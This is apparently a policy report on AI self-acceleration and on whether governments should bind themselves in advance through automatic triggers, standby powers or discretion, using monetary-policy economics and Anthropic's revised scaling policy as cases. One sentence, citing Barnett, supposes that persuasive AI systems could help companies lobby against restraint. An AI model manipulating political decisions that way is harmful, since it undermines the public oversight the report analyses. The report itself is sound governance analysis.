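# Rules versus discretion in committing governments in advance to a response to AI self-acceleration

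## AI that speeds up AI research, and three ways to settle a government's response in advance

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to write code, run experiments and monitor training, so each generation of systems helps build the next. *AI self-acceleration* is a marked increase in the pace of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research and development (R&D). A government that wanted to respond to strong self-acceleration, for example by slowing or inspecting the work, might have only months to decide. It could leave the whole decision until then, or settle part of it in advance, either through a law that takes effect automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold or through a power that a named official holds in reserve. Economists call the general choice *rules versus discretion* and have debated it mainly in monetary policy,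 where the question is whether a central bank should follow a formula or its own judgement.

### How AI research could feed on itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) describes how AI self-acceleration could start and what governments might do about it. Its twenty-two authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it concerns. The paper uses *intelligence explosion* to mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. That is the extreme case of self-acceleration. A doubling of the pace that then levelled off would also count, but would be much less alarming.

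They concentrate on software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods, because a company can use an improved system in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. More capable AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems, and the cycle repeats. Chan and colleagues estimate that this workforce could reach the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with an error of perhaps a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ. They divide the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 a model uses on a task that would take a human researcher one working day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text). The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to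 run than today's do.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on a race between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Chan and colleagues write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for effective research labour, and let quality grow over time as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress extra labour yields, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. After full automation, AI systems do the research, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the "returns to research effort". If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, each doubling of software quality arrives sooner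 than the last.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research, using the number of published authors as a proxy for labour. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The underlying averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. A recent estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency, counting gains from software alone, is 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year's worth of progress at today's speed takes about five weeks.

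That calculation holds only if *r* stays constant and nothing else slows progress. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for *r* extends well below 1 (to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other), so the data are also compatible with a loop that slows down. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly alongside software, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues also point to errors in the other direction, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

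Diminishing returns are only one of the four frictions they list. Research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a software-driven explosion looks impossible based on the limited evidence available, but nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up all the others. Some steps also take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

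### Whether the acceleration will come

Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to start an explosion in AI research, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching the required level. They rely on a calibration by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, of when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. They find that it would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many test scores, to raise R&D productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect per point, based on the gains that AI engineers report, is 9% since coding agents came into use, and increasing. They also reject an assumption, dating back to the mathematician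 I. J. Good in 1965, that full automation would be enough to start an explosion, because a fully automated laboratory would still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than its workforce grew.

Newer evidence suggests that at least one company has already sped up its AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes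 Iron* reports that sceptics, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees writing in a personal capacity, have complained about the missing data and about Anthropic's spending on computing power, which is growing faster still. METR had considered and ruled out extra computing power as the source of the speed-up. If METR is right, this is AI self-acceleration in the sense defined above, though not yet proof that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

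Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI systems do ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts built on benchmarks with records of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the systems are far less capable on the real tasks and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's own figures, in *Research acceleration*, give some support to both sides. In October, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March, but they still could not do most of these tasks alone. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, add that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking did. They think full automation might only sustain the current trend.

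It is also not obvious how a government should identify the point at which AI progress becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places that point where each gain in research capability adds more to future productivity than rising difficulty takes away. No particular level of intelligence marks it, and current evaluations do not measure how one improvement affects the next. A legislature that picked a capability score as its threshold would be guessing how that score relates to self-amplifying progress.

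### The argument for preparing early

Despite this uncertainty, Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must make their preparations "in advance" and activate them as evidence emerges, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. The mismatch is already visible. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, had spent four months in committee by late November 2026, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Software improvements double training efficiency in only slightly longer than that.

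Early action can also go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that moves too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly drafted power could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Fist and colleagues still favour preparing, in part because they expect an unprepared government to adopt a crude measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

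People can agree that governments should prepare and still disagree about how tightly governments should bind themselves. Chan and colleagues want preparations that someone can activate, but they do not settle whether a statute or an official should activate them. A government may also abandon a plan it made in good faith, which is the usual reason for wanting a *commitment device*. This is any arrangement made now that makes it difficult or impossible for a later government to depart from a planned response.

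### Automatic trigger, standby authority, executive discretion

A town whose reservoir may run low in summer could pass a rule that bans garden hoses as soon as the town engineer certifies that the water is below 40% of capacity. The ban would then take effect without another vote, so nobody would need the courage to impose it. This rule is an *automatic trigger*, a statutory provision under which a certified fact has a legal consequence with no further political decision.

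The council could instead give the mayor the power to ban hoses during a drought. A ban would take effect only if she chose to impose it, and she might decide against it because the farmers forecast rain. Lawyers would call this a *standby authority*. Or the council could pass no drought law and trust the mayor to respond under her general powers, by rationing water, trucking it in, pleading with residents or waiting. This is *executive discretion*, and it still allows a good deal of planning, as long as the plan does not bind her.

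These arrangements lie on a scale of how much someone still has to decide once the water is falling. Under an automatic trigger, the engineer only reads a gauge. A mayor with a standby power decides whether to impose a ban that the council has already designed, while a mayor without a drought law also decides what the response should be. Small changes in drafting can move an arrangement a long way along the scale. If the council writes "dangerously low" in place of "below 40%", the engineer has to judge whether the ban should take effect, and the automatic trigger works much like a standby power held by an unelected official. If the ban takes effect unless the mayor stops it within a week, a design called a *reversed default*, she still has a choice but must act in public to avoid the ban. A standby power that offers ten possible measures is close to plain discretion.

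### The parts of an advance commitment

Fist and colleagues describe a simple AI version in "if-then" form. The government specifies which automated R&D activities pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a company exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI capabilities or making further automation safer. A law that could actually operate needs several more parts. In the order in which they come into play, they are these:

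1. The *indicator* is the measured quantity on which the trigger depends. Chan and colleagues suggest the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, or the pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic has drawn a line for itself in terms of results, at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one.
2. The *certifier* is the person or body that declares that the indicator has crossed its threshold. Well-informed certifiers can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a conclusion that Anthropic itself had not drawn.
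3. *Activation* is the step from a certified fact to a legal effect. An automatic trigger makes this step a matter of course. Under a standby authority, an official has to take it.
4. The *prescribed response* is the measure that then comes into force. The options that Chan and colleagues raise include a limit on how far capabilities may increase within a given period and a pause in specific R&D workloads at data centres.
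5. An *escape clause* permits the government to suspend the rule under conditions that the rule itself states. The town might allow hoses during a fire; an AI law might make an exception for urgent work on cyber defence. An *override* is a different thing, a later political act that sets the rule aside from outside by repeal, amendment or postponement.
6. *Duration* settles when the response ends. It may run to a fixed date or lapse when the indicator falls back. It may also last until the government has finished some task of its own, as in a pending House bill whose pause on advanced AI development, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would continue until a new department had its staff and safety rules in place.
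7. The *legal lock* is whatever makes the commitment hard to undo. An ordinary statute has a weak one, because the next majority can repeal it. *Entrenchment*, which protects a law against change by an ordinary majority, is stronger.

As of December 2026, the binding law that bears on AI self-acceleration consists mainly of reporting duties, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Chan and colleagues find that existing frameworks either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. No US federal statute prescribes a response. Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking a bill that might add disclosure and audit requirements when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December.

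## Why a government may not carry out the response it planned

A government could sincerely announce that it will slow AI R&D once self-acceleration is under way, learn nothing new in the meantime, and still not act. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer the one it prefers when the time comes to act. Cowardice or bad faith can also stop a government from carrying out its plan, but time inconsistency can arise without either, so electing better people would not solve the problem.

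### Houses on the flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why a government might not carry out the response it planned. Its plainest example is a flood plain. Society would rather have no houses there, but once they are built, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let them flood. If families believed that the government would never build the dams, none of them would move in. But they can work out that if enough of them build houses, the government will protect them all. So unless a law forbids building, families build the houses and the US Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams.

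Officials make no mistake at any point in this example. Building the dams is the right decision once the houses are there, and the problem arises because the families foresaw that decision when they built.

Governments face the same problem with patents, and have dealt with it so thoroughly that few people notice it. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. But if a government always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions, so patent law sets the length of protection in advance.

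The general version needs only two periods. People make decisions x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second, and the government carries out a policy *p* in the second. Everyone agrees on *S*, a measure of how well society does. The best plan then satisfies

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p) + (∂x₁/∂p) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term is the effect that expecting *p* has on people's early decisions. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so a government that picks the best policy for the situation it finds considers only the first two terms. Kydland and Prescott call such a policy *consistent*. It matches the best plan only if expectations of *p* leave early decisions unchanged, or if changes in those decisions make no difference to society. The two can therefore differ even if the government weighs the whole future correctly. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five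 Years*, notes that this result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflict of interests.

### Inflation that buys nothing

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the same logic into a model small enough to solve by hand. In each period the policymaker tries to minimise a cost

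z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers. The first term is the harm that inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the gain from inflation that is higher than people expected. Surprise inflation can lower unemployment, and it also shrinks the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so Barro and Gordon reckon that each percentage point of surprise was worth about $10 billion to the government.

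Under discretion, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given. Raising inflation adds harm at the rate aπ and benefit at the rate b, so the policymaker stops where the two are equal, at π = b/a. People can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a. With no surprise, the second term is zero, leaving only the harm from inflation itself, b²/2a. If a rule binds the policymaker to zero inflation, people expect zero. Again there is no surprise, so unemployment is the same as under discretion, but the harm is zero. With a = 1 and b = 4, discretion produces 4% inflation and a harm of 8, while the rule produces zero inflation and no harm.

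A policymaker would not keep a bare promise of zero inflation. If people believed the promise, the policymaker could do better by setting inflation at 4%, because the gain from surprise would bring the cost down to −8. Barro and Gordon call this difference in cost the *temptation* to renege. It grows with *b*, so a war or a supply shock that makes surprise inflation more valuable also leaves the public with higher inflation and no benefit from it. They add that fear of losing its reputation can move a policymaker part of the way toward the ideal rule.

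A government facing AI self-acceleration would more likely do too little than too much, because companies and their customers would already have made plans on the assumption that it would hold back. Monetary policy is different, because a central bank is tempted to do too much and gains by surprising people. The closer model is therefore the flood plain, where people build houses expecting the government to protect them later.

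### Two expectations that both come true

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing AI R&D at the critical moment would avoid harm worth 100. If developers expected the slowdown, they will have borrowed less, signed shorter electricity contracts and found other uses for their computing power, so the slowdown costs society 60. If they expected no slowdown, they will have built data centres and sold services that pay off only if progress continues, so slowing down costs society 130.

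| What developers expected | Loss if the government restrains AI R&D | Loss if it does not | What the government chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 60 | 100 | Restraint |
| No restraint | 130 | 100 | No restraint |

Developers who expect restraint make it cheap, so the government goes ahead and they turn out to be right. Developers who expect no restraint make it too expensive, and they are right as well. The government has the same values in both rows and faces the same danger, yet society loses 60 in one and 100 in the other. (The table leaves out whatever society gains from the extra building in the second row. If that gain were worth more than 40, the unrestrained outcome would be the better one and there would be no reason to commit.)

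This makes the AI case a little more hopeful than the flood plain, where only the bad outcome can last without a law. Here a government might get the good outcome merely because developers believe it will act. But large developers can undermine that outcome. Suppose the cost of restraint rises in proportion to the share of the industry that has built heavily, from 60 when nobody has to 130 when everyone has. Restraint stops being worthwhile when its cost passes 100, which happens once that share exceeds four-sevenths, or about 57%. Two companies with 30% of the industry each could exceed that share by themselves. A large developer that would rather not slow down therefore has a reason to build heavily even if it expects restraint, because its building, unlike a small developer's, makes restraint less likely. In an industry with only a few leaders, the AI case can easily become like the flood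 plain.

A commitment device is meant to move everyone into the top row of the table, but it does so only if developers believe in it early enough to change their plans. The worst figure in the table, 130, is the result when a government binds itself by a law that nobody takes seriously and then has to obey it.

### What makes restraint more expensive over time

A planned response could also become harder to carry out for reasons other than mistaken or self-serving expectations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later decide that they should. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an international regime that prohibits training runs above a set amount of computing power and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres.

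Ten of the reasons concern capacity, where a government is willing to act but lacks the means. Chips may have spread too widely for anyone to track. Developers may learn to train large models across many small, unmonitored clusters. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed legal threshold. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

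The remaining five reasons concern political will. One is that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI, restraint would do more visible harm, and investors in data centres are already counting on continued progress. Another is the influence of AI companies, which Barnett expects to lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI systems. Barnett also thinks the people who rise to lead these companies tend to be those who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI. The other three reasons concern relations between states. Major powers may refuse to let rivals inspect their data centres, leaders may be unwilling to punish violations, and a more divided world, or a war between the United States and China, could make an agreement impossible to negotiate.

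Only some of these reasons are time inconsistency in the strict sense. Dependence fits well to the extent that companies and their customers build it up because they expect no restraint. Lobbying fits less well because Kydland and Prescott assume that society's goals stay the same, whereas a government that companies have won over wants something different from the one that made the plan. A commitment device might still hold in that situation, but it would protect the current majority's choice from a later majority, which is harder to justify in a democracy. No commitment can supply missing capacity, so a trigger that orders chip inspections will change nothing if inspectors cannot find the chips.

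Barnett also rates five of the ten capacity pathways as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. He gives none of the political pathways that rating, and he considers company influence and the refusal of inspections reversible. These are one researcher's judgements, and he admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. If he is roughly right, though, a government that becomes unwilling to act can become willing again, and the damage depends on what happens in the meantime. He recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, which would keep the means of restraint available. He would also let people keep using existing AI systems during a period of restraint, so that a government would give up less by acting and be less tempted not to act.

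### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Governments have made few promises of this kind, so the best-documented case comes from a company. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the first framework of its type. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

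Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes some narrower promises. The company will delay a highly capable model while it makes a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company will also delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and it cannot yet match them.

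Anthropic (2026) attributes the change mostly to what it had learned. Its capability thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, have not shown that the risk is high. US policy had also moved towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company seemed unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the most demanding security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

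Whether this is time inconsistency depends on how much of it was unknown when the commitment was made. The ambiguity of the thresholds seems not to have been foreseen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting at Anthropic, says it was a mistake to imagine a single risk threshold that would be crossed early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade governments to act. He thinks a pause in the grey zone between "not clearly safe" and "clearly dangerous" would probably look like crying wolf.

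Anthropic now says that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Its 2023 policy already addressed this concern with an escape clause for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. Williams and Freund recount that the second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky attributes the change mainly to flaws in the design and does not claim a recent discovery about regulation.

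Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it describes as reasonable cost, but the next levels would have been far more demanding. Karnofsky says that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without a pause, potentially of years, or something equivalent. So Anthropic kept its promise while the requirements were manageable and withdrew it as much harder ones approached. By then the promise had already had part of its effect, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement. A government thinking of abolishing patents is in a similar position once inventors have filed, because the promise of protection has already influenced what they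 did.

A company that had learned from experience might have behaved in much the same way, and the public record cannot fully distinguish learning from time inconsistency. The redesign of the thresholds looks like learning, because their ambiguity is mainly a reason to write better ones. But dropping the pause looks like time inconsistency, because that decision depended more on the behaviour of rivals, which Anthropic had foreseen.

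Williams and Freund still think Anthropic chose the best of its options. It could have kept the pledge, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Instead, it did what this report calls an override and explained itself openly. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

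Several critics in the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were less forgiving. One said that people had made career decisions in reliance on the promise, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics. Another objected that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. That critic is right, since the only constraint was Anthropic's own procedure for amending the policy. Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May 2026. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a statute would fare. A government can also impose the same pause on every company in its territory, which Anthropic could not do. That removes the main reason for the withdrawal within one country, but a government that pauses alone still has rivals abroad.

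### Overreaction after an incident

Governments can also do too much. After a frightening incident, a legislature may adopt a measure that it would have rejected a month earlier and will later regret. Fist and colleagues fear a broad ban on data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced a moratorium bill that would impose one.

In the same invented example, suppose a ban on all new data centres would cost 200. It would not be worth imposing to prevent harm of 100, but it would seem worthwhile in the week after an incident, when voters put the harm at 300. If the slowdown that costs 60 were already law, legislators could use it at once and would have less reason to improvise.

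Kydland and Prescott's theory does not cover this failure, because it assumes officials who judge correctly at every moment, and a panicking legislature judges badly. The remedy also differs, because a trigger that guarantees a minimum response does not stop a parliament from adding a ban. Preventing overreaction requires a ceiling on the response, or a date on which emergency measures expire unless legislators renew them. But an incident is also evidence of how large the harm is. If the harm really is 300, a ceiling chosen in calmer times would hold the response too low.

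### Should a government that has learned something stay bound?

Karnofsky's general objection to a rigid commitment is that it makes the wrong action harder to take later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but makes the right action harder if they did not. He would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change of policy is a betrayal. The objection is especially strong for AI, because a government that legislated in 2023 would have been writing rules for chat interfaces.

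Part of the reply is that a rule can take new facts into account. Kydland and Prescott treat uncertainty as a side issue, because a plan can specify beforehand what to do in each observable circumstance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes the same point with its flood plain example. A government could adopt the rule "no flood relief, period", or one that prescribes different responses to different circumstances. An automatic trigger is already a rule of the second kind. If a government thinks it may learn that automated AI R&D is less dangerous than it feared, it can write an escape clause now that specifies what evidence would show this.

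A government that commits to a response in advance gives up the freedom to act on reasons that nobody else can check. Suppose one government has learned that the harm is worth 50, not 100, while another has only noticed that restraint would now cost 130. Both will decide against restraint, and both can claim to be acting on new evidence. Developers deciding what to build cannot tell in advance which kind of government they will face. If any claim to have learned something is enough to release a government from its plan, developers have good reason to build on the assumption that it will be released, and the cost of restraint rises towards 130.

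A rule set in advance works for news that someone could have listed beforehand, but much less well for the measurement problem that Anthropic reported, where no test could settle whether a model had crossed the line. Surprises like that require someone to be able to change the rule. Kydland and Prescott accept this, but they want the change to be slow. They suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could amend a rule to get out of applying it now, and they would allow faster changes in an emergency. A two-year delay may be tolerable in monetary policy, but the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate would take less time than that. A correction would therefore arrive too late to matter, and an exception for emergencies would cover almost every case in which the rule applied.

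## When a fixed rule does better than free judgement

A rule does most harm when events differ from what its drafters expected, whereas the greatest harm from free judgement comes when the people exercising it are under pressure. A small model compares both harms on the same scale and shows when a government should bind itself even though it will know more later.

### Pressure against surprise

Let θ be the strength of response to AI self-acceleration that would be best for society, measured so that its average is zero. If the government responds with strength *r*, society loses (r − θ)², so an error of two units does four times as much harm as an error of one.

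A government with executive discretion observes θ when the time comes. But companies and their customers have built on the assumption that it will hold back, so it chooses θ − b, where *b* measures the pressure on it (and has nothing to do with the *b* in Barro and Gordon's model). Its response is always *b* units too weak, and discretion therefore costs b². A fixed rule cannot adjust to θ at all. The best it can do is prescribe the average, zero, and its expected loss is then the variance of θ, written σ². The rule wins when

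σ² < b²

or, put another way, when the typical surprise is smaller than the pressure.

This assumes that the legislature got the average right. If it misses by *e*, the loss under the rule is σ² + e², so a legislature that misses by *b* or more would have done better to leave the executive free, however small the variance. But the model also understates the case for a rule, because it ignores developers who would build less if they expected the rule to hold.

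An automatic trigger does better than a fixed response because it reacts to an indicator. Suppose the indicator and the right response, θ, are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and θ has standard deviation σ. A rule that prescribes the best response for each reading then has an expected loss of (1 − ρ²)σ². If σ is 2, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the loss from 4 to about 2. The improvement depends on how well the indicator tracks the right response, which is different from how accurately it measures AI progress. A government might know exactly what share of research is done by AI systems and still learn little about how strongly to respond.

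### An escape clause with a price

Suppose θ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and *b* is also 2. Discretion and the fixed rule then have the same expected loss, 4. Now suppose the rule stays at zero, but the government can depart from it by incurring a political penalty of 16, in the same units as the losses. The calculation is the same whether the government uses an escape clause or an override.

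The government would like to respond with θ − 2, so by its own lights obeying the rule costs (θ − 2)². It departs when that exceeds 16, which happens when θ is below −2 or above 6. The first has a probability of 15.9%, and the government uses the clause to weaken the response. The second, in which it strengthens the response, has a probability of 0.1%. Whenever the government departs, society loses 4, because the response is still two units too weak. The cases in which the rule holds contribute 2.34 to the expected loss, so the total is

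2.34 + 4 × 0.16 = 2.98

which is about a quarter less than under either pure arrangement.

In this example, the government uses the clause almost only to weaken the response, and society gains every time. When θ is below −2, obeying the rule would have caused society a loss of more than 4. But the penalty for departing from the rule has to be high enough. With a penalty of 4, the government would weaken the response whenever θ was below zero, including many cases in which the rule was closer to the right response, and the expected loss would be 3.57. The clause fails when the danger is greater than expected. When θ is between 2 and 6, society would be better off if the government accepted the penalty and responded more strongly, but the pressure on the government makes the existing rule look adequate. That happens in 15.7% of cases, about as often as the useful weakening.

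The result also depends on who bears the political penalty of 16 for departing from the rule. A minister's embarrassment or lost seat need not harm anyone else. But if departing from the rule means weeks of deadlock in the legislature during an emergency, the 16 also counts as a loss to society. The expected loss then rises to 5.54, and the government would have done better with a rule that had no escape clause, or with no rule.

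*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) describes an institution that may avoid most of this loss. A policymaker appoints a conservative central banker, who keeps average inflation low but responds to shocks in output less well than society would like. The policymaker can dismiss the banker, but doing so also harms the policymaker. In ordinary times that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore pressure to change policy. When a shock is extreme, the benefit is larger and the threat of dismissal becomes credible. The banker then gives way, so in principle no dismissal takes place.

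A legislature could do the same with an AI trigger by giving it to an agency more cautious than itself, whose head it could remove only with visible political damage to itself. The agency would resist ordinary lobbying and yield in an extreme case. But an agency head reacts to the likelihood of being removed, whatever the cause, so companies that lobbied hard enough to make removal worthwhile for the legislature would get the same concession the agency would make in a real emergency.

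### A minimum response

A fixed response with an exit is still crude. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) looked for the best restriction of any kind on a central bank that has private information about the economy. They found a simple one, which is to legislate a cap on inflation and let the bank choose freely below it. The economist Matthew Canzoneri had conjectured in 1985 that the answer would be complicated, because the bank can claim every year that this year is special. The cap should be tighter the more severe time inconsistency is relative to the importance of the bank's private information. If time inconsistency is severe and the private information is unimportant, the bank should have no discretion.

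In Athey and colleagues' main example, the bank behaves much like the pressured government above. It adjusts inflation to its information exactly as it should, but always sets it too high by the same amount. Their result depends on the strong assumptions that the bank faces the same problem forever, that each period's shock is independent of the last, and that the distribution of shocks satisfies a technical condition (a "monotone hazard"). They give examples in which that condition fails and the best policy depends on the bank's past claims.

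Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar answer for a person who will learn her needs later but will also be tempted to overspend. The best restriction includes a minimum level of saving. It rules out only spending so high that her earlier self would not have approved it for any possible need, so it loses no useful information. At more moderate levels, her earlier self cannot tell need from temptation and has to leave some room for both. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum. They apply the same reasoning to governments inclined to spend too much, for which the minimum becomes a spending cap. They note that the problem arises from information nobody else can verify, because a contract could depend on anything an outsider could check.

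A government under pressure to hold back on AI errs towards weakness, so the cap becomes a floor. The trigger prescribes the least that the government must do and leaves it free to do more. In the numerical example, the best floor is −1.04, about one unit weaker than the best average response. (The way to find it is to raise the floor until it equals the average of θ over the cases in which it binds.) It binds in about 68% of cases, and the expected loss is 2.58. The floor therefore beats the fixed response with its escape clause, and nobody has to pay a political cost. It can also be combined with one:

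| Arrangement | Expected loss if only politicians bear the political cost | Expected loss if society bears it too |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Fixed response | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Fixed response, departure costs 16 | 2.98 | 5.54 |
| Floor at −1.04, no departure | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Floor at −1.04, departure costs 16 | 2.27 | 3.30 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the government exceed the average response when it wants to. But a floor does not prevent overreaction after an incident, when *b* changes sign and the government needs a ceiling instead.

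Amador and colleagues show that a simple minimum is exactly optimal only if the distribution of needs does not fall too steeply over the range in which the person chooses freely. Otherwise it can be better to forbid some middle range of choices while allowing those on either side. Sometimes it is even better to waste resources on purpose, to make a choice unattractive to anyone who does not really need it. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) shows that this can happen even with only two possible levels of need, which Amador and colleagues had thought impossible. A political cost that society bears is waste of this kind, so it should not be ruled out merely for being wasteful.

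### Audits and penalties

If nobody can check what a government claims to know, one remedy is to pay for verification. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2020) study an overseer who can verify the facts at a cost. When that cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause. The better-informed party can act freely within the limit, or ask for verification and then take the action that the verified facts justify.

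This works well with the floor. Suppose the floor binds, and verification would set the response at exactly θ. The government wanted θ − 2, so by its own measure the verified response gives it a loss of 4. Staying at the floor gives it a larger loss only if the floor is stronger than θ. The government therefore asks for an audit exactly when the floor is too strong, and has no reason to ask merely because it is under pressure. An AI statute could copy this by letting the government go below the minimum once an independent auditor had confirmed the grounds.

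Halac and Yared find that when verification costs more, the overseer may do better to verify only intermediate actions, though the simple escape clause is always best if the overseer cannot commit itself to inefficient choices. For AI, much of the burden of verification would be the time it takes. An audit as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would use up about a seventh of the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up. An auditor also has to be able to find the answer, and knowing how much AI research has sped up does not settle what a government should do about it.

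All of this assumes that the government obeys the floor or accepts the penalty that the rule sets. But governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) drops the assumption and models a government that can always overspend. Society can respond only with penalties, which have a maximum size and hurt society too. In the model, society does best by imposing no penalty while the government stays within the limit and the largest available penalty, not a moderate one, when it exceeds the limit. If that penalty is weak and the shocks that would provoke a breach are rare, the best limit is one that the government will sometimes break, so a breach doesn't prove that the rule was badly designed.

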